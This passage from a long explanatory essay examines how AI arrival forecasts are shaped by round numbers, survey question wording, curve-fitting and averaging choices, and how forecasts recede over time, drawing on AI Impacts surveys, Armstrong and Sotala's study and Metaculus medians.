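The relevant quantity for a forecast is the wait until the event. For someone in 2026 who says "2040", the wait is fourteen years, and a 10% margin is about a year and a half. A 10% margin on the number 2040 would be 204 years, far wider than any forecaster means. If forecasters' precision is proportional to the wait, they will give finer dates as an event approaches, even if they learn nothing new about it.

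The AI survey answers favor certain round numbers more than a simple preference for multiples of five would explain. Thirteen of Adamczewski's eighteen percentiles are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 years, the same sequence as many countries' coins and banknotes. Each number is two or two and a half times the one before. Only five of the twenty multiples of five up to 100 are in the sequence, but they account for ten of the fourteen percentiles that are multiples of five in that range. This is not a formal test. The nine round intervals among jessicata's forecasts from 2025 are weaker evidence, since seven of them are 5, 10 or 20 years and the other two are 15 and 25.

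Large gaps between round numbers can hide real disagreement. If forecasters use only the sequence 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on, and choose the number proportionally closest to their belief, everyone who expects a wait of between about 14 and 32 years will say "twenty years". In 2026, that answer would cover dates from 2040 to 2058.

Near forecasts can also be round, but in smaller units. Krifka gives "eighteen months" as an example of an approximate age for a child, whereas "twenty months" sounds exact. Similarly, four of the near forecasts in jessicata's collection name the end of a year. None of those years ends in 0 or 5, but the end of a year is a round date for anyone who thinks in months.

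### Shared reference dates

People also choose dates that are already used for planning. Governments set climate targets for 2030 and 2050, companies write strategies for the end of the decade, and charts of future trends often stop at these years. A forecaster who expects superintelligence within such a period may give its last year as the date.

If forecasters share a reference date such as 2040, their forecasts should cluster there whether they make them in 2024, 2025 or 2026. If they instead round the wait to twenty years, the cluster should move from 2044 to 2045 and then to 2046. The 2023 survey results fit the second explanation better, because the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were round numbers of years that did not end in round calendar years. But the question asked for a number of years, so respondents had little reason to think of a calendar date. Kruel's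 interviews did ask for a date, and the round years in the answers could come from either the habit of speaking in round numbers or shared reference dates.

Other people's earlier forecasts are also reference dates, and they need not be round. In 2022, for example, Musk forecast AGI by 2029, the same year Kurzweil had given in his much older forecast about the Turing test. Musk may have taken the year from Kurzweil or reached it independently.

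Copying makes agreement between forecasters much less informative. When ten people independently estimate 2040, their errors partly cancel out, but if nine of them copied the tenth, there is only one estimate. For cases in between, if the forecasts are equally uncertain and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *ρ*, *n* forecasts contain as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, so ten experts who agree on 2040 may provide less evidence than two who worked separately.

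Several kinds of evidence could show whether forecasters copied a date:

- **Timing.** Copied forecasts should appear after a well-known person names the date, mainly among people likely to have heard it.
- **Unusual dates.** Many forecasts of 2037 soon after a prominent forecast of 2037 would suggest copying, because few people choose 2037 as a round number.
- **Revisions.** If the original forecaster moves the date without giving new evidence and others follow, they were probably relying on that person's judgment.
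- **Reasons.** Independent forecasters should be able to give their own assumptions and explain how these lead to the date.

A more conclusive test would be an experiment in which researchers show a random half of respondents someone else's forecast of 2037 before asking everyone for a date. If that half named 2037 more often than the other half, the forecast must have influenced them. Dates in the questionnaire can have a similar effect.

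Forecasters can also agree because they used the same evidence, in which case their forecasts aren't independent. Two people who extend the same graph of AI progress may both arrive at 2040 without having heard of each other. If the graph is misleading, both will be wrong for the same reason. The correlation in the formula includes such shared errors, so it can be high even when nobody has copied anyone.

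### Two forecasts of 2040

Suppose that at the start of 2026, two experts both say "2040". The first has calculated that some measure of AI capability must double 12.6 times to reach human level. At one doubling a year, that gives August 2038, which she rounds to 2040. The second has made no calculation. He feels that human-level AI will take longer than a few years but will probably arrive before the middle of the century, and 2040 sounds about right.

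The first expert has good reasons not to say "August 2038". *Modeling (im)precision in context* lists two common explanations for why people round numbers they know exactly: a round number reduces the risk of saying something false and is easier to say or remember. Her result is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on an assumed doubling time. If the doubling time is 10% longer, the wait becomes 13.9 years and the date moves to late 2039. If it is 10% shorter, the date moves to the spring of 2037. A 10% error therefore changes the date by about 1.3 years, nearly as much as rounding 2038.6 to 2040.

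Someone who hears only "2040" could try to estimate how likely it is that the expert calculated the date rather than relying on a hunch. Suppose half of experts have a calculated date near 2038.6 and half have a hunch, and that 50% of the first group and 80% of the second would say "2040". The probability that the answer came from a calculation is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or 38%. If both groups were equally likely to say "2040", it would remain at 50%. These percentages are invented, and without real ones we can't reliably tell from the answer how the expert chose it. We won't be able to tell from the outcome either, because if human-level AI arrives in 2043, both forecasts will be three years too early.

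Asking both experts how a 10% longer doubling time would change their forecasts could reveal the difference. The first can repeat her calculation and answer "late 2039", while the second has no doubling time to change and may say "2040" again.

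## How survey questions and averaging shape the dates

Some of the round dates in AI forecasts come from the people who write the surveys. If researchers ask for the probability of human-level AI within twenty years, the respondent chooses only the probability, not the number of years. Even a date that isn't round, such as the survey date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), depends partly on how the researchers asked for a forecast, which words they used and how they combined the answers.

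### Dates chosen by the questioner

AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents in how many years an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (fixed-probabilities questions). It asks the other half how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-years questions). For HLMI, the last interval is 40 years instead of 50 because of a typo, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Grace and colleagues kept the 40 years in 2023 to keep the results comparable, so the 2023 survey has direct answers about HLMI by 2063 but none about 2073.

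The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated threats to humanity, asked about the years 2030, 2050 and 2100. A report on the contest will therefore contain many round years, whether or not the participants favor round numbers.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 about both human-level AI and superintelligence. They defined HLMI more weakly than AI Impacts did, as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For superintelligence, they asked how likely it was within 2 years of HLMI and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Their abstract reports that experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years" after HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom chose the 30-year interval themselves. A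 straight line between the two medians reaches 50% after about 19 years. The median for 30 years also differed between groups, from 90% among participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks to 50% among a group of the most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts later used the same two intervals in its own surveys.

For HLMI itself, Müller and Bostrom let respondents select any single year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". Of the twelve median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance across the four groups of experts, seven end in 0 or 5, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The questionnaire can't explain this excess, since 2041 was as easy to select as 2040. Three of the five exceptions are 2022, 2023 and 2024, ten or eleven years after the survey. Some respondents may have thought of "ten years" first and then converted it to a date.

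Other surveys have offered only a few answers to choose from. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organizers asked for the earliest date when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The options were within 10 years, 11 to 25 years, 26 to 50 years, more than 50 years and never. The last two each received 41% of the votes. These votes don't give a median year, because "more than 50 years" covers both 2057 and 2500.

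A fixed set of answer choices can also make similar beliefs look different. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a March 2016 survey in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. An expert who expected HLMI in 2040, the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and superintelligence 19 years later would also have had to choose "more than 25 years", even though Etzioni's results look far more skeptical than Müller and Bostrom's.

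### Asking for a year or for a probability

Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions measure the same belief. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20" when asked how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, half the researchers got each type of question, and the two groups' answers did not match. In 2023, those asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. For those asked for probabilities, Adamczewski gives medians of 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years and 50% only at 40 years.

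Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged curves for each group. The first group's average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) and the second's after 34 years (2057). They assigned the question forms at random, so the difference in form almost certainly caused the gap.

The same effect appears in other surveys. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine learning researchers, most of them in the autumn of 2019. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form gave timelines 57% shorter than the others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a regression on the 2016 AI Impacts survey that implies timelines about 29% shorter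 with that form. In the 2023 survey, the figures of 17 and 34 years make the difference 50%. Because the definitions and calculations differ, these percentages do not show that the effect is growing or shrinking, but the fixed-probabilities form gave shorter timelines each time.

The way a question is asked also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. The first group's typical forecast would therefore have been unusually cautious in the second group.

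The difference has two plausible explanations, though the surveys were not designed to test them. First, someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can easily express this in the fixed-years form by giving low probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities form, they have to type "never" or an enormous number, and may settle for a large but ordinary one. Second, respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years in the fixed-years form may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread their probabilities across it. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

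People round their answers to both forms of the question. Adamczewski's tables of the fixed-years answers for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) contain eighteen percentiles. Sixteen are multiples of five percentage points, although five of those are zeros. Sixteen of the waiting times in the other form are also round. Each point on a respondent's curve therefore usually has two round coordinates, one chosen by the researchers and one by the respondent.

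Rounding a probability also shifts the implied date. The median fixed-years forecast for HLMI rises from 30% at 20 years to 50% at 40 years, an average of one percentage point a year. At that rate, rounding to the nearest five points changes an answer by at most 2.5 points and moves the date by up to about two and a half years.

### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the question changes the date even more than its form. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, which are 69 years apart although they should be close. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

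The individual medians from 2016 are even harder to reconcile. When AI Impacts asked researchers how many years away a 50% chance of each milestone was, the median was 40 years for HLMI but 50 years for AI that could do the job of an AI researcher, which is only one of the things HLMI would have to do. The median was 90 years for all occupations (FAOL) but 100 years for an occupation that respondents had themselves picked as one of the last to be automated. When the survey instead asked for the probability twenty years ahead, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Random subsets of respondents answered the HLMI and occupation questions, so these medians do not show that any one person held contradictory views.

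Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they describe several differences between the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not. Some may have estimated when society would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

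The earlier date gets more attention. Adamczewski checked twenty publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date or probability for either event. Six of them reported only HLMI, and one reported both HLMI and FAOL. The sample is small, but a reader who relied on these publications would usually see 2047 and not learn that a similar question had produced 2116.

### From round answers to 2047

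Grace and colleagues cleaned the survey answers before calculating the 2047 date. Some respondents typed a calendar year when asked for a number of years, so the researchers subtracted 2023 from it. An answer of "2040" therefore appears in the data as 17, which looks unrounded. They also replaced "never" with 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom had left "never" answers out of their averages. For a 90% chance of HLMI, 28 respondents answered "never", and including them would probably have made the median later than 2075.

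Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. A gamma distribution gives a waiting time *t* a probability density proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*). The shape *k* determines how the probability builds up in the early years, and the scale *θ* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. They used a computer to find the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and those the curve gives for the same years.

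Suppose a respondent gives the median answers for HLMI: 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers very closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

Other answers fit badly because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for later or never, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. He found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. Zhang and colleagues also point out that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that human-level AI may never exist.

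Grace and colleagues then averaged the fitted curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. This can turn round answers into an unround date. In a simplified example with two people, the first expects a 50% chance within 10 years and the second within 40. If both have gamma curves with a shape of 1, the chance that the event has still not happened halves every 10 years for the first person and every 40 years for the second. After 18.6 years, the first curve has reached 72% and the second 28%. Their mean is 50%, so the combined forecast gives a 50% chance within 18.6 years.

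When the two question forms were combined, the mean curve for HLMI, based on 1,714 responses, crossed 50% in 2047, or 24 years after the survey. The fixed-probabilities form alone gave 17 years, and the other form gave 34. If Grace and colleagues had used only the fixed-probabilities form, they would have reported 2040, and readers might have thought the researchers had simply chosen a round number.

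### Pooling and taking the median

Adamczewski reanalyzed the same survey and got a 50% date of 2073. He treated HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combined the answers with equal weight. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. For each year, he then took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. His comparison with the original method gives these dates:

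| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL is 2110 here and 2116 in the original paper. This six-year difference would be large for a near-term forecast, but it is small compared with the others in the table.

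Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 probably comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski reports that when he analyzed them separately, his method gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of combining curves, the mean of the probabilities and the median of the gamma parameters. Both gave a 50% date close to 2060.

The choice between mean and median matters more at the early and late ends of the forecast. Suppose three people give FAOL probabilities of 1%, 2% and 90% by some early year. The mean is 31% and the median is 2%, because one confident person raises the mean but not the median. In distant years, when most people are nearly certain, a few doubters pull down the mean but not the median. The median forecast therefore starts rising later and approaches 100% sooner than the mean.

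The table shows the effect on the later dates. In 2110, the mean curves have reached 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so an equal mixture of the two would be at 65%. Adamczewski's median curve for the same combined questions reaches 80% in 2103. His 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years in the original HLMI forecast, even though he added answers from a question with a much wider range.

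This extra confidence comes from the method, not from new knowledge about AI. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and "moderate" confidence in pooling the two questions. He chose the median because it conveniently gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He is much more confident about replacing the gamma distribution, but that change hardly affects the combined forecast.

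He is very confident about how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of their forecasts ranges from 1% to 60% by 2048, when his combined forecast is 20%, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, many respondents are near zero and many others are near certainty, so few of them hold a view close to the average probability of about 50%. The narrow 95% band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire graph.

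### How much each choice moves the date

The next table compares the size of these effects. Each row except the last compares dates from a single survey.

| Choice | Dates for a 50% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities or fixed-years form, 2023 | 2040 or 2057 | 17 years |
| Original HLMI forecast or Adamczewski's reanalysis, 2023 | 2047 or 2073 | 26 years |
| Median or mean of the years given, Müller and Bostrom | 2040 or 2081 | 41 years |
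| HLMI or FAOL, 2023 | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |
| Rounding a date to the nearest five years | for example, 2047 or 2045 | at most 2.5 years |

Müller and Bostrom's mean date is 41 years later than their median, although both come from the same people's answers to the same question. A few people chose very distant years, which pulled the mean later because the survey allowed years up to 5000 but none before 2012.

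Rounding a finished forecast to the nearest multiple of five moves it by at most two and a half years. Respondents who round more coarsely can move their dates further. Someone who expects a wait of 30 years but answers "20", for example, moves the date by ten years. Across hundreds of respondents, some of these errors cancel because other people round up, but they will not cancel completely if people prefer certain numbers, such as 20. Rounding by respondents could therefore have shifted the 2047 date by more than two and a half years. To measure the shift, researchers would need to know what respondents believed before they rounded.

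## Is advanced AI always twenty years away?

A forecaster can round a date without letting it recede, and can let a date recede without rounding it. Rounding concerns one forecast, such as 2040 in place of 2038. A forecast recedes when its date moves later as the years pass, so that the event stays about as far away as before. To detect this, we need at least two forecasts of the same event, made some time apart. Here are three invented forecasters:

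| Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2026 | Round interval? | Movement of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in twenty years" (2036) | "in ten years" (2036) | yes | none |
| "in twenty years" (2036) | "in twenty years" (2046) | yes | 10 years later |
| "in seventeen years" (2033) | "in seventeen years" (2043) | no | 10 years later |

The rate of slippage is the number of years the predicted date moves later, divided by the number of years between the forecasts. It is 0 if the date stays the same and 1 if the expected wait stays the same. A negative rate means the date has moved earlier, and a rate above 1 means the expected wait has grown.

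According to an old joke, fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) describes the AI version, Platt's law, which is Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about thirty years ahead. Alexander suggests that people might choose thirty years because nobody will ask which current research could succeed by then, yet many listeners expect to be alive, and the forecaster will probably have retired. If people say "thirty years" to mean "hard but not impossible", they will keep saying it, because it fits equally well in any year.

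### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and Sotala tested this idea in 2012 on the 95 timeline forecasts they had collected. Armstrong replaced each range with its midpoint, and used the 50% year where a forecaster gave one and the median expert's date for a group of experts. Some forecasters gave dates only for superintelligence or for a partial form of AI. He left those dates unchanged because there were few of them, and about as many were for AI above human level as below it. He had to use judgment on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

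Armstrong and Sotala then counted the years from each prediction to its date:

| Forecasters | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

They concluded that experts and non-experts may choose their dates through similar psychological processes. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, most of them made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. These failed predictions had much the same pattern of waiting times as the others.

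Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise finds that people judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters can do neither. The experts' predictions also differed widely, often by fifty years.

In the same study, Armstrong and Sotala tested a different explanation, the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the claim.

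AI Impacts later reached the same conclusion from the forecasters' ages. If the law were true, a thirty-year-old would typically expect to wait about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about fifteen, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation in the revised collection was −0.017, meaning age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting time.

### Objections to the study

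The preference for 16 to 25 years is modest, and Armstrong and Sotala call it weak evidence. Only 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) fell in that range. That is clearly more than the 20% that would fall in any ten-year band if people spread their predictions evenly over the next fifty years. But a smooth distribution that peaks around twenty years could also put a third of predictions there, without anyone favoring the number twenty.

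The samples are also too small to show that experts and non-experts forecast alike. The shares differ by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

The failed predictions are a biased sample because they include only forecasts whose dates have passed. By 2012, for example, a forecast from 1990 could have failed only if it gave a date within 22 years. A newer prediction can also resemble the failed ones and still be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, a 2012 forecast of "in twenty years" will have been correct, even though the same forecast was wrong in 1972.

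Armstrong's rule for reducing statements to one date also affects the count. "Within forty years" becomes forty years if read as a deadline, but if read as a range, its midpoint is twenty years, in the middle of the favored band. AI Impacts similarly objects that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean nearly the same thing.

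People who make public predictions may also differ from their colleagues, since people with surprising views have more reason to publicize them. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public predictions by similar groups. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest roughly matched, with a typical difference on the order of a decade. AI researchers in Kruel's interviews had a median of 2062, against 2051 for AI researchers' public statements. The mix of speakers matters too, since the median public prediction after 2000 was 18 years earlier among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers.

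Relying on public statements matters most for the early decades, when few people made them. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists about when human-level AI would arrive. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and it suggests that most researchers at the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction, following their rule of using the median expert. A history based on public statements therefore makes researchers of the 1970s look much more optimistic than most probably were.

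AI Impacts' shorter version of the collection leaves out surveys such as Michie's, as well as repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. By AI Impacts' own dating method, the typical wait in this version is thirty years rather than twenty. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its waiting time was 0.13, so waits grew slightly if they changed at all. If forecasters as a group had kept to a fixed date, waits would have shrunk. This is only weak evidence that AI forecasts receded, because most of the predictions were made within the same twenty years, which left little time for the forecast dates to move.

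### How a correct forecast can recede

Suppose a certain level of AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.966^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.966, or 20.0 years. In 2026, a forecaster who knows this will give 2046 as the median arrival year. If it has not arrived by 2036, the same forecaster will then give 2056. The median moves back one year for each year that passes, a slippage rate of 1, even though neither forecast is mistaken.

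A forecaster could truthfully keep saying "in twenty years" for a long time. Someone who started in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave AI its name, would have had about a 9% chance of still being able to say it truthfully in 2026.

Whether it is realistic to assume a constant yearly chance of advanced AI depends on what its development still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is work that mainly takes labor and money. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the necessary idea could come next year or in a century. A roughly constant chance is reasonable if AI also depends on an unknown idea. But if engineers only have to complete a known list of tasks, each completed task should bring the date closer.

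Beliefs other than a constant chance can also make a correct date recede. The invented forecaster from the first section had a median of 2034 at the end of 2026, a wait of eight years. If the AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster drops the 27% of probability assigned to those four years. The median of what remains is 2040, a wait of ten years. The wait grows because of the long tail of later dates, even without any bad news about AI research.

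A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance of achieving advanced AI should expect a longer wait as years pass without success. Suppose that in 1956 somebody considered yearly chances of 3.4% and 1% equally likely. Their median wait would have been about 35 years. By 2026, seventy years without success would have reduced the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 15%, and the median wait would be about another 57 years. Repeating a twenty-year forecast for seventy years therefore makes sense only if the forecaster was very sure of the yearly chance or saw enough progress to offset the lack of success.

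### When repeated revisions show a mistake

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Anyone who expects to lower their forecast next year, whatever happens, should lower it now. In the constant-chance example, the probability of arrival by the end of 2046 is 50% at the end of 2026. A year later it will be 100% if the AI has arrived (a 3.4% chance) and 48% if it has not (a 96.6% chance). The weighted average is still 50%. The forecaster will probably make many small downward revisions, but the small chance of a large upward one balances them.

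Repeated delays therefore point to a mistake when the passage of time alone can't explain them. An engineer who said in 2016 that only ten years of known work remained, finished that work on schedule and still says "ten years" in 2026 left something out of the original estimate. The evidence of a mistake is stronger if the same forecaster makes it about other technologies too. Suppose someone gives each of ten unrelated technologies a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. If those estimates are right, the chance that none arrives within twenty years is only about 1 in 1,000.

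Repeated moves to earlier dates need a different explanation, because waiting without success can only push a date later. The forecaster must have received good news or changed their reasoning. If the news is better than expected every year, they were probably too pessimistic at first or are reacting too slowly. Two or three such moves are weak evidence of this, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes get several pieces of good news in a row.

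Some forecasters move their dates both later and earlier. AI Futures named its scenario *AI 2027*, but its model at the end of 2025 gave a date of 2034 for superintelligence. Its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These dates may not refer to exactly the same event, but they have not stayed a fixed number of years away.

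### Survey dates since 2016

The AI Impacts surveys are a better test than a collection of public statements because they put nearly the same questions to similar groups. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions and again surveyed authors from two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

Alexander compared the two surveys' median dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or assembling any Lego set. Over six years, the dates moved later by a median of three years, a slippage rate of 0.5. The rate would be 0 if the dates had not moved and 1 if the milestones had stayed the same number of years away. Five of the 32 dates moved earlier, three of them by 14 years or more.

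Rounding explains part of this pattern. Eight milestones moved by exactly one year, from 2026 to 2027, because the median wait was ten years in 2016 and five years in 2022. Another five moved by exactly six years because the wait stayed at five or ten years. When people answer in five-year steps, a wait either stays the same or jumps, so a small change in beliefs can make a forecast appear to recede by the full six years or hardly at all.

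The dates for human-level AI have moved much further. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports results from a fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL):

| Survey | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | FAOL | Wait for FAOL |
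|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059. Grace and colleagues imply that it was 2060, because they describe the 2023 forecast of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous one.

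From 2016 to 2022, respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed, so the expected wait fell by about six years. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL), another description of human-level AI, moved 26 years later, so the expected wait grew by 20 years. Researchers therefore seemed to keep a fixed date for only one of the two.

After 2022, both dates moved earlier. Between 2016 and 2024, the wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from the forecast moving from 2061 to 2042. If respondents had still expected a 45-year wait in 2024, they would have said 2069.

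The largest change, 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, which may have changed many researchers' expectations. But Grace and colleagues explain that AI Impacts also expanded the sample from two publication venues to six, so some of the difference could come from who answered. This is less likely to explain the further five-year move in 2024, when the survey again used six venues.

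The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

A wait of 18 years falls within the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found common. Someone who saw only the 2024 result could conclude that AI is still "twenty years away", though the wait had been 45 years in 2016. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the median AGI date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records. Those dates are 24 and 21 years ahead, but without earlier answers to the same question they cannot show whether the expected date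 has moved later.

Other recent forecasts are much shorter. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of these, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The sample is small, and the survey defines AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to meet than HLMI.

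Alexander has also moved his own dates earlier. In 2023, he expected AI that could do anything humans can in 10 to 40 years, or between 2033 and 2063. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, he put the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Part of the change probably comes from the later forecast's lower threshold.

### Two years away on Metaculus

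A shorter version of the receding forecast seems to have appeared on Metaculus, a website where people make predictions and receive scores for accuracy. Since January 2020, its users have been forecasting the date of "weakly general AI" in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). These are some of the median dates:

| Forecast made | Median date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
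| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, a period of about eleven months, the median moved sixteen months later, a slippage rate of 1.5. Starting in February 2025 instead gives a rate of about 0.6, because Metaculus users moved the date earlier that spring and summer. Over the whole life of the question, the predicted wait has shrunk from 35 years to about two. According to Alexander, the forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose again, and dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published results for a larger model, PaLM.

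The recent delay in the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI is no larger than the passage of time alone would produce. In August 2025, users gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. Removing that part, because the AI had not arrived by then, moves the median to July 2029, or about January 2029 with a smoother curve. The actual median was August 2028, so users delayed the date by less than their earlier forecast implied, perhaps because they saw signs of progress. This is only a rough check, since different people may have forecast at different times.

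The definition could also delay the date. The question requires "a single unified software system" that, according to Alexander, must pass the SAT (a US college admissions test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. Developers must also test the system and announce the result, so AI could have all the necessary abilities before anyone runs the tests on one system. In 2022, one highly ranked Metaculus forecaster was already more worried about whether any AI would take all the tests than about whether one could pass them.

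Metaculus has a separate question about "general AI", which also requires expert-level answers in any subject, programming skill and assembling a Lego set. The median forecast was 31 July 2032 in February 2025, according to Metaculus, and September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The date for this harder question therefore moved back only about one or two months over thirteen months.

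## How past AI forecasts turned out

An AI forecast is too early if its date passes without the event, and too late if the event comes first. The best-known failures, from Herbert Simon's in 1965 to Elon Musk's in 2024, were too early, but most systematic scoring since 2022 has found forecasts that were too late. The two errors become apparent at different times, which affects every tally of hits and misses.

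### Dates that passed without the event

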